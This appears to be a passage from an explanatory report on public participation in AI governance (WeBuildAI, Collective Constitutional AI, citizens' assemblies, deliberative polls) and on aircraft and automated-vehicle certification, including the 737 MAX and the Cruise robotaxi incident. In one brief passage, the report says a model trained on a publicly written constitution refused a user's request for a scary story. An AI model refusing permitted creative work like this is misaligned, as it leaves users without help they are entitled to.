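Researchers can invite people affected by a particular system or a random sample of the public. Affected people know their own situation and bear the consequences of a bad decision. Broward County, for example, could have asked defendants and victims of crime which of COMPAS's errors they considered worse. Members of a random sample may have no special knowledge of the system, and their authority comes from resembling the wider public.

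### Participatory design

In participatory design, users or affected people help make decisions about a system. The practice began in Scandinavia in the 1960s as a way to give workers a say in planning their jobs and workplaces. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023) sorts later versions by how much control participants have. Designers who consult people ask for their preferences, for example by having them rank a list of options. Designers who include people let them discuss the options, and designers who collaborate with people let them help invent the options. Participants have the most control when they own the project and decide how it runs as well as what it produces.

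In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) went well beyond consultation. They spent a year with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity whose volunteers drive surplus food from shops and caterers to shelters, food pantries and similar organisations. Employees chose the recipient of each donation by hand, and one employee might handle more than 100 donations on a busy day. They often chose whatever was convenient, so 20% of the recipient organisations got 70% of the donations. The charity wanted software that would spread the food more fairly, but sending more to poor neighbourhoods could mean longer drives for volunteers. The researchers let the people involved decide how much further a volunteer should drive to reach a poorer neighbourhood, which is a question of values.

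The charity emailed its contacts, and the researchers accepted people roughly in the order they replied, while checking that their backgrounds varied. The 23 participants (counting one couple as a single participant) were three employees, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteer drivers and six donors. All but one were white. The researchers paid them $10 an hour. The people who eat the food did not take part, because the charity had no contact details for them and the researchers thought these people knew too little about how deliveries worked. Staff at the recipient organisations spoke for them instead.

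### How WeBuildAI combined people's judgements

Participants first compared 40 to 50 pairs of imaginary recipients that differed in eight respects, including travel time, local poverty and the date of the last donation. A program used these choices to estimate how much weight each person gave to each factor. Most participants then wrote their own scoring rules, saw graphs of both their rules and the program's model, and chose the one that represented them better. Ten of these 15 participants chose the program's model.

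The two methods could produce different opinions from the same person. One employee's written rules favoured poor areas, but her choices between pairs favoured short journeys. She decided that the model based on her choices was closer to what mattered in practice. Her answers depended on the form of the question, as they did for respondents in the AI Impacts surveys, but unlike them she could see both answers and pick one.

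For each donation, every participant's model ranks all the possible recipients, and the software combines the rankings using the Borda rule. With three options, a first place earns two points, a second place earns one and a third place earns none. Participants also discussed how much influence each group should have. On average they gave the charity's staff 46% of the votes, recipient organisations 24%, volunteers 19% and donors 11%. In the following invented example, everyone within a group agrees:

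| Group | Votes | Ranking | Points for A | Points for B | Points for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 46 | A, B, C | 92 | 46 | 0 |
| Recipient organisations | 24 | B, C, A | 0 | 48 | 24 |
| Volunteers | 19 | B, A, C | 19 | 38 | 0 |
| Donors | 11 | C, B, A | 0 | 11 | 22 |
| Total | 100 | | 111 | 143 | 46 |

Option A has the most first places, with 46 votes against 43 for B, but B wins because no group ranks it last. The Borda rule tends to favour options that most people find acceptable. Participants did not have equal voting power, however. Three employees shared 46 votes, about 15 each, while each of the eight people from recipient organisations had three. Participants justified this by the staff's knowledge of the whole operation. An employee also makes the final choice from the software's top 12 recommendations, so the charity gave up less power than the voting might suggest.

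Lee and colleagues tested the software on 1,760 past donations:

| | Employees' actual decisions | WeBuildAI |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality between organisations (0 is equal, 100 is one organisation getting everything) | 68 | 42 |
| Median donations per organisation | 2 | 4 |
| Median poverty rate in the areas served | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The software spread the food more evenly and sent more of it to poor areas, without lengthening journeys. But these results don't show that participation caused the improvement. Choosing recipients at random gave an even lower inequality score of 32, and the researchers did not test software that engineers had designed without participants, which might have done as well by simply favouring poor, nearby organisations. The better argument for participation is that it gave the people involved a legitimate way to decide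 how much poverty should count.

Through the process, the charity's employees also discovered that they were applying different rules from one another, and that volunteers cared less about driving time than the staff had assumed. Most participants said they trusted the charity more afterwards, but one volunteer trusted it less because she had seen how little weight the staff gave to poverty and access to food. When the paper appeared, use of the software for real donations was planned but had not begun.

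### How often participants gain power

WeBuildAI is unusual. Delgado and colleagues reviewed 80 research papers describing participatory work on AI systems and interviewed 12 of the people who wrote them.

| What participants could do | Projects, out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Shape the user interface | 80 |
| Take part more than once | 18 |
| Help to set the system's scope and purpose | 8 |
| Influence the model, its objective or its decision thresholds | 8 |
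| Stay involved throughout the project | 3 |
| Reject the use of AI | 0 |

Project leaders chose the participants in 74 of the 80 cases. Most projects asked people for their preferences once, after somebody else had decided what to build. The zero in the last row partly results from how the reviewers found their cases. If participants had persuaded a team to abandon its system, the team would probably not have published a paper about designing it.

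A more recent review seems to contradict these findings. Mushkani (2026), in *Voices in the Loop*, catalogued 131 participatory AI projects and found that participants helped define the problem in 85 (65%), compared with the 10% that had a say over purpose in the earlier review. Much of the difference probably comes from the choice of cases. Mushkani accepted only projects with a documented way for participants to influence decisions, and included community-led projects and public registers of algorithms as well as research papers. The catalogue relies on what projects publish about themselves, mostly in English or German, and is not a census. In both reviews, participants rarely worked on the model itself. In the newer one, they helped train a model in 16 projects and helped develop a model in nine.

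### Unpaid labour and cover

Critics argue that much of this activity benefits the organisers more than the participants. Sloane and colleagues, as summarised by Delgado and colleagues, distinguish participation as work, as consultation and as justice. People who label data or correct a system's mistakes participate as workers, often without pay or recognition, and a company that calls this participation makes ordinary labour sound like shared power. Consultation can also mislead if the company has already made the important decisions. *Reconfiguring Participatory Design to Resist AI Realism* (2024) argues that companies have an incentive to stage participation because it helps them spread AI. Some researchers call this "participation-washing".

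Unpaid labour and lack of power are separate complaints that need separate remedies. People can earn $10 an hour and have no power over a system, or sit on a committee that can veto it and still work for free. *The Right to AI* (2025), which examines nine participatory projects, adds that people consulted late can no longer influence the basic design and often feel that they are there only as a token.

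The researchers Delgado and colleagues interviewed mostly shared the ideal but said they could not achieve it in practice, because managers set the goals, grants ran out, and academics needed to publish quickly. One admitted that "participatory" often meant two hours of someone's time, but thought this better than nothing. Another pointed out that nobody can vote on 100 decisions a day, which is a good reason to let people train a model that votes for them, as in WeBuildAI. A little participation is better than none only if organisers are honest about how little it is. A two-hour workshop can improve a screen layout, but a company misleads people when it cites the workshop as evidence that a community accepted the system.

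Critics and practitioners have proposed that organisers let communities choose their own representatives, bring people in before deciding whether to use AI, and return to the same people as the design changes. Participants can also build tools for their own purposes. Birhane, Isaac and colleagues (2022), in *Power to the People?*, give the example of Turkopticon, which lets people who do small online jobs through Amazon Mechanical Turk rate their employers. Mushkani proposes that any project claiming to be participatory publish at least the stage at which people took part, which groups they came from, which decisions they could influence, and how their input became a decision. This record would let outsiders recognise a project in which participants decided nothing, though it would not make a project fair.

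### A constitution from 1,002 Americans

The people affected by a charity delivering food in one city are fairly easy to identify, but a general-purpose chatbot affects so many people that its developers may prefer to ask a sample of the public. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) tried this with Anthropic's method of training a model on a "constitution", a written list of principles. During training, an AI system compares possible answers and picks those that better fit the principles. Anthropic's staff had written the existing constitution, drawing on sources such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The researchers, from Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project, wanted to see what would happen if the public wrote one.

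A survey company recruited 1,002 US adults who matched the population by age, sex, income and region, but not by race, which the company could not track. The researchers excluded people who had not recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because trials without this filter had produced more nonsense. Participants saw short instructions and answers to common questions, then used the online platform Polis to vote on statements about how a chatbot should behave. They could add their own statements for others to vote on, but did not discuss the statements with one another. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements and later removed duplicates, nonsense and proposals that training could not carry out, such as having the AI report crimes. This left 275 statements.

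The researchers chose among the statements using a measure called group-aware consensus. Software grouped participants by their votes and found two groups, one nearly twice as large as the other. It then estimated the share of each group that would agree with a statement and multiplied the two shares. If 86% of each group agrees, the score is 0.86 × 0.86, or 0.74. If 98% of the larger group but only 40% of the smaller one agrees, the score is 0.39, even though about 79% of all participants may agree. The cutoff was about 0.72, so the constitution would include the first statement but not the second.

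*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is a kind of majority rule. Multiplying the groups' shares of support protects a minority that is large and distinct enough for the software to identify as a group, but not a smaller one scattered among the other groups. The cutoff was also fairly arbitrary, because the researchers set it so that the public constitution would contain 95 distinct ideas, as many as Anthropic's own. If the software had found three groups, a statement with 86% support in each would have scored only 0.64 and failed.

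### What the public constitution changed

About half of the ideas in the two constitutions overlap. The public's version puts more emphasis on objectivity, presenting all sides of a question and meeting the needs of people with disabilities. It also describes good behaviour to encourage, rather than bad behaviour to avoid, more often than Anthropic's does. It has no close match for several of Anthropic's principles about not offending people from non-Western cultures and not appearing to give medical or legal advice. Statements that put the common good above individual liberty, or the reverse, failed because the two groups disagreed about them.

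Huang and colleagues trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same. The two models were equally good at mathematics and at answering questions on many subjects. On a test of social stereotypes, the model trained on the public's constitution showed less bias in all nine categories, especially disability. But it reflected the political opinions of Americans slightly less well, whatever their politics, probably because it declined to take a position more often.

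Human raters scored Anthropic's version slightly higher for harmlessness, so the paper overstates the result when it describes the models as equally harmless. The difference was 22 points on the Elo scale, which is used to rank chess players, and was just statistically significant. On the usual Elo scale, a 22-point lead means raters would prefer Anthropic's version about 53% of the time.

The public's principles also had effects that their supporters may not have wanted. One principle was to choose the least scary response, and the public's model refused to tell a scary story when a user asked for one. Participants had voted on general rules without seeing how a model would apply them. Huang and colleagues suggest showing participants examples of a model's behaviour and letting them deliberate. They also left the model to decide what to do when principles conflict, and people are most likely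 to disagree about those cases.

The researchers told participants in the instructions that they would use the rules to instruct their chatbot directly, and that voters would play a part in decisions at a leading AI laboratory. The rules shaped the experimental model but had less effect on Anthropic's products. When Anthropic released its Claude 3 models in 2024, it announced that it had added a disability rights principle from this work. The company chose which of the public's ideas to use in its products, so this was consultation in the terms of participatory design.

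### Citizens' panels and deliberative polls

Citizens' assemblies give a smaller random sample more time to learn and argue. In 2025, the AI centre of EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, organised one in French-speaking Switzerland with researchers at the University of Geneva. According to the EPFL AI Center, the national statistics office supplied 7,000 random addresses of people aged 16 or over, balanced by age and sex. A survey collected the opinions of 734 residents, and 40 randomly selected people then met as an assembly. The centre's *Citizen's Assembly on AI* reports that they wrote 20 proposals, which focus on privacy, transparency and meaningful human control. The organisers present the proposals as guidance for policymakers, who are not required to follow them.

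A deliberative poll also brings a random sample together, but asks its members the same questions before and after they deliberate. It measures how opinions change and does not require the group to agree on a text. In November 2025, for example, Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab held an industry-wide forum with Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft on AI agents, which plan and act on a user's behalf. The lab's *People Shaping AI* describes how 503 people in the United States and India read briefing materials, questioned experts and talked in small groups online. Academics and non-profit organisations had checked the materials for balance.

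At first, participants favoured using agents for low-risk tasks but were wary of using them in medicine or finance. After deliberating, they were more open to these riskier uses, provided that the agent protected their privacy and, for example, asked for approval before completing an action. They also wanted agents to ask users about cultural norms instead of guessing. The lab's announcement gives the direction of these changes but no percentages, so readers can't tell from it whether a few participants changed their minds or most did. It also mentions no commitment by any of the six companies to follow the results.

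Participants may have become more accepting of agents because they lost unfounded fears, or because the materials and experts presented agents favourably. An earlier forum with Meta helps a little in choosing between these explanations. About 60% of its participants had used ChatGPT, and those who had not were generally more cautious about what chatbots should be allowed to do. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2024) reports that the two groups moved towards each other during the discussions. The users' views must therefore have shifted too, which would be unexpected if the event had only persuaded sceptics to accept the technology. The difference between users and non-users also raises a doubt about Collective Constitutional AI, which excluded people unfamiliar with generative AI and so may have left out some of the most cautious members of the public.

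Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab used control groups in an October 2025 poll about Colorado's law on AI systems that make decisions about people. Members of a control group answer the same questions without deliberating, which shows whether opinions would have changed anyway. *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, the lab's report on the poll, lists 202 participants from across the United States and 52 from Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67 people. The participants considered AI in employment, healthcare and housing, and the legal duties of the companies that make and use it. The Colorado sample is so small that the margin of error on a percentage can be as large as 14 points.

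People with a place in the negotiations could influence the outcome more directly. TSS Colorado's *Working group reaches consensus on fixes to Colorado AI regulations* reports that a policy group that included the head of the state's Chamber of Commerce later agreed unanimously on how to change the law. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* describes a proposal for a permanent citizens' assembly on AI and society to advise the UK government, which might give ordinary citizens a more regular role. Unlike a one-off panel, a permanent assembly could return to a subject and ask ministers what they had done about its earlier advice.

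### Whether participants judged risk

Most of these projects asked people how a system should behave rather than how dangerous it was. The food charity's participants weighed fairness against distance, and the Americans on Polis voted on rules for a chatbot. Stanford's participants came closer to judging risk when they decided which tasks were too sensitive for an agent without safeguards, and the Colorado poll asked who should be legally responsible. The lab's summary did not describe anything like the Delphi panel's estimates of the probability of catastrophe in either case.

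When people did name dangers, they mostly named present ones. EPFL AI Center's *AI, good servant, bad master* lists cyberattacks, deepfakes and privacy as the main concerns in the Swiss project. Similarly, AI researchers in the London survey mentioned misuse and misinformation far more often than extinction. But organisers choose the subject, and people in a forum about how agents should handle payments have little reason to bring up extinction. Companies have also sponsored discussions of narrower products. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *AI Wearables* describes a project with Meta in which 550 people discussed privacy and user controls for wearable AI devices. These results therefore don't show that the public considers catastrophe unimportant.

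The public constitution includes principles against AI threatening or eradicating humanity and against AI controlling or ruling humans, which suggests that people do think about these risks. The researchers supplied the statement about threatening humanity, but participants added that AI should not wish to eradicate humans and should never control them. Anthropic's constitution has about a dozen principles on such matters, including several on an AI's desire for power or self-preservation. The difference in number means little, because the researchers merged similar statements from the public but left the repetition in Anthropic's list. Participants also did not rank the principles, so the constitution cannot show whether they cared more about extinction or about clear, concise answers.

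### Including a billion people

More than a billion people now use AI, and it also affects people who have never used it, such as job applicants rejected by an employer's software. A random sample of 1,000 people is enough to estimate the percentage who hold an opinion to within about three points, whether the population is a million or a billion. Such a sample is hard to draw because no statistics office has a list of everyone in the world. It is also hard to write questions that mean the same thing everywhere. A survey of Americans alone cannot represent people in other countries. *The Right to AI* cites PRISM, an international survey of 1,500 people about how AI should behave, which revealed disagreements between cultures.

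Random samples can easily miss small groups that a system harms severely. Suppose a model's mistakes fall mainly on speakers of a minority language, who make up one in 1,000 people. A random sample of 1,000 people would include one of them on average, and would have a 37% chance of including none. Even if one takes part, a single vote will not affect the result. Organisers would need to seek these people out, as participatory design does. The two approaches therefore work better together, with a random sample for rules that concern everyone and targeted invitations for harms that fall on a few.

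People who were not part of an assembly may reject its conclusions. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* discusses this objection, raised by the political philosopher Cristina Lafont. If deliberation changes participants' minds, they no longer agree with the population they were chosen to represent, and most people will not have heard the arguments that persuaded them. One reply is that the result shows what the public would think if everyone could consider the matter properly. This reply gives a government good reason to listen to an assembly, but is weaker as a justification for telling someone who disagrees that the public has decided.

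Some proposals try to involve far more people. An article in Fortune (2023) proposed a global assembly that would agree on the limits of AI and a bill of rights, with local assemblies to write specific policies and online platforms to collect ideas from everyone else. Its precedent was the Conference on the Future of Europe, which combined four panels of 200 randomly selected citizens with a website that had five million visitors. In *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI*, Konya, Schirch and colleagues (2023) used AI to run large online discussions, find points on which different groups agreed, and turn these points into draft policy clauses. Experts and members of the public then revised the draft before a final vote. Software can process millions of comments, but each participant can read only a few and must trust the software to represent the others fairly.

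*Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) proposes that people contribute parts of an AI system, which could then vote on decisions much as the models in WeBuildAI do. The researchers acknowledge that they assembled and ran their test systems centrally and have not created collective governance. They also suggest that contributors' votes could depend on how much they contributed. That might reward people for their work, but it would give the least influence to those who have no time, skill or data to offer, and none to people the system affects without their knowledge.

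## Certification of aircraft and road vehicles

A regulator sets safety requirements for a new aircraft, and the manufacturer shows that its design meets them. Airline passengers bear the risk of a crash, but nobody surveys them about how safe the aircraft must be. The requirements replace an open-ended dispute about acceptable risk with narrower questions that engineers can answer using tests and calculations. The answers are reliable only if the assumptions behind them are sound, and outsiders can find those assumptions hard to check.

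### From severity to a permitted probability

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies the designs of American aircraft. Under its guidance on the systems of large aeroplanes, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the manufacturer first identifies how each function could fail and classifies each failure by the severity of its effects. The classification determines how often the failure is allowed to happen.

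| Severity | Typical effects | Highest permitted probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significantly more work for the crew, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | A crew too overloaded to rely on, or a few serious or fatal injuries | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

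With rare exceptions, no single fault may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely the fault is.

According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, the figure of one in a billion flight hours comes from an overall goal of less than one accident caused by system failures in every 10 million flight hours. If a large aircraft has about 100 possible failures that could each cause a fatal accident, each can account for a hundredth of that total.

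If 1,000 aircraft of one type each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, they fly 90 million hours in total. A failure that happens once in a billion hours has about a 9% chance of occurring in that time, which fits the FAA's description of a failure that nobody expects during the life of the whole fleet. If 100 different failures each happened at that rate, the fleet would have about nine accidents, which is the highest rate the overall goal allows. Certification can produce agreement largely because engineers who design to the billion-hour limit do not have to decide again what accident rate is acceptable.

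The FAA requires more than a calculation. A design that meets the numerical limits provides "some, but not necessarily sufficient, evidence" of compliance, and manufacturers also use engineering judgement and tests on the ground, in simulators and in flight. For some equipment, the FAA requires particular design features or demonstrations of reliability instead of a probability. Evacuation equipment is one example, because so many things can lead to an emergency evacuation that nobody can estimate the chance of the equipment failing when people need it.

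### Redundancy and shared causes

Engineers usually meet the catastrophic limit by dividing a function among subsystems, so that a disaster requires several failures at once. For example, an aircraft might have two sensors that each fail once in 100,000 hours, and losing both would be catastrophic. If the failures are independent, the chance of both happening in the same hour is 1/100,000 × 1/100,000, or one in 10 billion, which is a tenth of the limit.

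The table shows what happens when the assumptions change.

| Assumption | Chance of losing both sensors, per hour | Compared with the limit |
|---|---|---|
| The failures are independent | 1 in 10 billion | 10 times lower |
| 1% of failures have a cause that disables both sensors, such as ice | About 1 in 10 million | 100 times higher |
| The failures are independent, but the backup can stay broken unnoticed until an inspection every 1,000 hours | About 1 in 20 million | 50 times higher |

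In the second case, a third identical sensor would not help, because the ice would disable it too. To meet the limit, shared causes would have to account for fewer than about one failure in 10,000, and demonstrating that would take a very large number of recorded failures. In the third case, the backup is already broken about 0.5% of the time on average, and if the main sensor fails during that time, both are lost.

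The FAA expects manufacturers to look for shared causes of failure and to eliminate dangerous hidden failures where practical. But the analysis can only include causes that somebody has thought of.

### Who takes part

Engineers from the FAA and the manufacturer do most of the work of certifying a particular aircraft, but a wider group helps write the requirements. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2022), a proposed rule, names a standing advisory committee on rulemaking, several working groups on subjects such as flight controls and engine installation, and the FAA's European counterpart. The public can comment on proposed rules, but useful comments on hidden failures require considerable technical knowledge.

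Industry also writes many of the detailed standards. In November 2026 the FAA accepted revised industry standards for stall behaviour, structures and electrical systems in small aircraft (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Accepts Updated Part 23 Certification Standards*). Manufacturers can show compliance by following an accepted standard.

The process is slow. In 1998 a working group warned that methods designed for simple systems might not be adequate for complex electronics and software. The FAA and manufacturers adopted additional methods, but the FAA did not replace the 1988 general guidance on system safety until 2024.

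The FAA also delegates part of its own work through a programme called Organization Designation Authorization, in which a manufacturer's employees check on the agency's behalf whether a design complies. They know the design well, and the FAA could not easily hire enough engineers to replace them, but they are reviewing their own employer's work. Dean and colleagues describe how engineers defer to finished specifications. Under delegation, the regulator also defers to the company's judgement that it has met those specifications.

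### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA certified the 737 MAX in March 2017 as the latest version of an aircraft it had first certified in 1967. The new model had larger engines in a different position, which affected its stability in some conditions. Boeing therefore added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle at which the wing meets the air. In October 2018 in Indonesia and March 2019 in Ethiopia, false readings from a sensor triggered MCAS repeatedly and the pilots lost control. The two crashes killed 346 people.

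Boeing had assumed that pilots would deal with a malfunction, and federal guidelines set the expected response time at four seconds. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the committee's Democratic staff, describes a simulator test that should have cast doubt on these assumptions. One of Boeing's own test pilots took more than ten seconds to diagnose and respond to an unwanted activation of MCAS, and judged the result "catastrophic". Boeing did not tell the FAA or airlines about the test, and no rule required it to. Most pilots who flew the aircraft did not know that MCAS existed.

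The assumption about pilots affected the rest of the analysis. If pilots correct a fault within four seconds, its effects may be mild, and the rules permit a higher probability that it occurs. If they need more than ten, the same fault can be catastrophic, and the rule against single faults would then forbid a design that relies on one sensor. The FAA would have examined MCAS more closely if Boeing had classified it as critical to safety, but Boeing did not. Careful calculation later could not have corrected this mistake.

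The day before the Indonesian crash, MCAS malfunctioned on the same aircraft, but the crew recovered after an off-duty pilot in the cockpit told them which switches would stop it from pushing the nose down. The captain did not mention those switches in the maintenance log, so the next crew did not have this information. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times during their flight.

In 2013 a Boeing employee authorized to act for the FAA agreed to a plan to describe MCAS as part of an existing function, which would help Boeing avoid stricter certification and additional pilot training. In 2016 an employee with the same kind of authority raised concerns about repeated MCAS activation and faulty sensor data, which both contributed to the crashes. Boeing did not adequately investigate these concerns, and the employee did not pass them on to the FAA.

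### What the inquiries found, and the 2020 reform

*Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, a 2021 audit by the Department of Transportation's inspector general, found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process. Yet the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. The audit also concluded that the delegation programme did not make delegated staff independent enough, and that FAA guidance did not adequately cover new technology in old aircraft models.

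The House staff were harsher, accusing the FAA of "regulatory capture", meaning that it had come to serve the company it regulated. They documented cases in which FAA managers overruled their own specialists in Boeing's favour, and cited a draft survey of FAA safety employees in which 43% of respondents thought the agency delegated too much and 49% doubted that anyone would address safety concerns. Their report comes from one political party's investigation, but the inspector general's audit supports its main criticism of delegation.

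The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020 kept delegation but required manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA. It also limited what the FAA could delegate before checking assumptions about how people would behave. Fierce Sensors' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight* reports that the law allows larger fines for manufacturers that put undue pressure on delegated staff. Such pressure was one of the allegations in an earlier $1.21 million settlement with Boeing. The FAA's 2024 guidance, which carries out another part of the law, places more emphasis on documenting failures and how long pilots take to respond to them.

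These changes address what went wrong with MCAS quite directly. But the Department of Transportation OIG lists two of its 14 recommendations as still open, including one to update the rule for adding new technology to existing models. Congress is also under pressure to speed up certification. Mondaq's *Congress Seeks To Streamline Advanced Air Mobility Certification* describes a bill that would set expected timelines for approving new kinds of aircraft, such as electric air taxis, and require guidance on delegating that work. A Senate committee approved an amended version in July 2026.

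### Why learned components are hard to certify

Aviation software could traditionally be certified because people write it to meet written requirements. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* explains that developers must link each function to a documented requirement and show through testing that the software meets it. A machine learning model learns its behaviour from data, so an engineer can require it to recognise a runway but cannot point to the part of the model that meets the requirement. The FAA's *Technical Discipline*, a page about its work on machine learning, acknowledges that traditional design assurance is not enough for such systems.

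Testing can replace only part of this evidence. To be 95% confident that a failure happens less than once in *N* hours, a manufacturer needs about 3*N* hours of representative testing without a failure. That is 300,000 hours for the "major" limit of one in 100,000 hours, and three billion hours for the catastrophic limit, or about 340,000 years for a single aircraft flying continuously. Simulation can add hours, but only under conditions that someone has chosen to simulate.

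Redundancy is also less reliable. Two copies of the same model will make the same mistake when they receive the same unfamiliar image, and two different models may do so if they learned from similar data. Multiplying their failure rates wrongly assumes that they fail independently, as it would for two sensors that can ice over together.

In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) also warned that operators may trust a system's outputs too much or too little, and that putting a person "in the loop" is not enough. It expects evidence that the person's role is realistic in both normal and abnormal conditions. Boeing had relied on 737 MAX pilots without giving them the information they needed.

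### The unfinished aviation standard

SAE International and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for aerospace, have had a joint committee on machine learning since 2019. Its members come from industry, public authorities and universities, and representatives of the manufacturers Airbus and Thales chair the European side. The committee's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (SAE International, 2021) reviews how existing standards fit machine learning. The committee then began work on a new standard, called ED-324 by EUROCAE and ARP6983 by SAE.

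SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA, describes a cautious first version of the standard. This version covers only supervised learning, in which people supply examples with the correct answers, and only models that stop learning before they enter service. Manufacturers may not use it for functions whose failure would be more severe than "major". The committee agreed on machine learning partly by leaving out the most dangerous uses. Classifying severity correctly is therefore as important as it was for MCAS, because a manufacturer that wrongly classified a hazardous function as "major" could use a standard never intended for it. The first version also leaves out human factors and information security, which the committee is studying separately.

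Even this limited document has taken a long time. SAE's first ballot ended in April 2025 and produced about 1,800 comments. The committee planned a second ballot for March 2026 and publication that June. EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, still lists ED-324 as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. A report on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, is due in mid-2027.

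### What European and US regulators plan

EASA has moved further towards binding rules than the FAA. In November 2025 it proposed general requirements for AI that assists people or works with them, covering technical assurance, human factors and ethics. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that public comments closed in March 2026 and that EASA had not published its responses as of September. A second proposal will adapt the requirements to particular areas of aviation. In June, EASA extended its draft guidance to systems that operate with little or no human intervention.

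The FAA has published a roadmap but no timetable. Weitering (2024), in *FAA Issues First Artificial Intelligence Roadmap*, contrasts this with EASA's roadmap, in which the agency expects fully autonomous airliners around 2050. Unmanned Airspace reported that the FAA planned to ask applicants to disclose any use of AI early and to involve itself directly in their projects because the projects were unusual. Direct involvement would reduce the reliance on company staff that caused trouble with MCAS, but would require more FAA engineers who understand machine learning.

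Neither agency gives the public much say in whether a system is safe enough. EASA surveyed aviation professionals about the ethics of AI, and two thirds rejected at least one of the uses it described, according to CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper*. Money.ro's *Putem avea încredere în zborurile de pasageri asistate de inteligența artificială?* reports that EASA is preparing a survey of the general public on five possible uses, including aircraft that taxi by themselves. The results will inform EASA's guidance but will not decide whether it authorises any system. Keeping public opinion out of authorisation is reasonable when the question is how often a sensor fails, but harder to defend when it is whether an airliner should fly without a pilot, because passengers may object for reasons unrelated to the probability of a crash.

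### Road vehicles and the safety case

Road vehicles have no equivalent of the billion-hour limit that regulators everywhere accept. In the United States, under a 1966 law, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration sets safety standards, and manufacturers certify that each of their vehicles meets them, without the agency's prior approval. The agency can later investigate defects and order a recall. Its traditional standards cover equipment such as brakes and lights, not how well software drives. Since 2021, the agency has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems, and some states require their own permits.

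Developers of automated vehicles often rely on a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular place. A company might claim that its cars are safe enough to carry passengers in one city. It would divide this claim into smaller ones, such as that the cars detect pedestrians at night, stop safely if a sensor fails and get help when they are stuck. It would then support each with tests, analysis or driving records. UL 4600, an American standard published in 2020, lists subjects that a safety case for an automated vehicle should address, but does not set a minimum level of driving performance.

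A safety case suits driving on city streets, where nobody can list every possible situation and assign it a probability. It also shows the company's assumptions to anyone who can read it. But the company decides how to divide the argument and which evidence to include, and a reviewer can find a weak claim more easily than a missing one. If the company keeps the document confidential, outsiders can't check for either.

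Driving records alone take a long time to show whether a self-driving fleet is safer than human drivers. Slightly more than one person dies for every 100 million miles that Americans drive. By the same rule as for aircraft tests, a fleet would need to drive well over 200 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is lower. After each major software update, the earlier miles may no longer count.

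In most European countries, Japan and others that apply United Nations vehicle regulations, a government authority instead approves each type of vehicle before it goes on sale. In 2020 the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted Regulation 157, which covers cars that keep their lane on a motorway while the driver does something else. It originally applied only up to 60 km/h, and an amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h from 2023. If the driver does not respond to a signal to take over, the car must normally keep driving for at least ten seconds before it begins an emergency manoeuvre to stop. This gives the driver more time than the guidelines allowed 737 pilots.

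A broader UN regulation would cover systems that can complete a journey without a driver. A UN working party finished the draft in January 2026, with a World Forum vote planned for June. The draft combines evidence including an audit of how the manufacturer manages safety, a safety case, tests and continued monitoring on the road. One version is for countries where the government approves vehicles. Countries where manufacturers certify their own vehicles, such as the United States, can adapt the other. The two groups of countries could then ask for similar evidence while still disagreeing about whether a government should check it before the vehicle goes on sale.

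### Robotaxis in San Francisco

In August 2023 two robotaxi companies, Waymo and Cruise, asked the California Public Utilities Commission for permission to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at all hours. The companies argued that their cars caused less harm in crashes than human drivers did, but city officials were worried about robotaxis interfering with emergency services. The fire department had recorded 55 such incidents that year, including cars blocking fire engines and driving into emergency scenes. Collision records would not include a stationary car that delayed an ambulance without hitting anything.

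Residents complained about cars that stopped in the road and blocked traffic. Some blind people welcomed taxis with no driver to refuse their guide dogs, while wheelchair users objected that the cars could not carry them in their wheelchairs. Crash rates per mile would not settle this disagreement, because it is about who can use the service. The commission approved the expansion by three votes to one after hours of public comment, in which people affected by the cars could speak but had no power to set conditions.

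That October, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car struck her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Pulling over is usually the safe response to a collision, but the software did not detect that she was underneath. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits and accused the company of misrepresenting the safety of its technology. The department said Cruise had not initially shown it the video of the dragging, but Cruise disputed this. As with MCAS, the regulator depended on the company for information about the failure.

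California later addressed one of the fire department's complaints in a law that took effect in July 2026. The law requires operators of driverless cars to maintain a telephone line for emergency services and to direct their vehicles away from an area when responders tell them to. It does not require the cars to carry wheelchairs.

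## How far safety and ethics researchers work apart, and attempts at joint work

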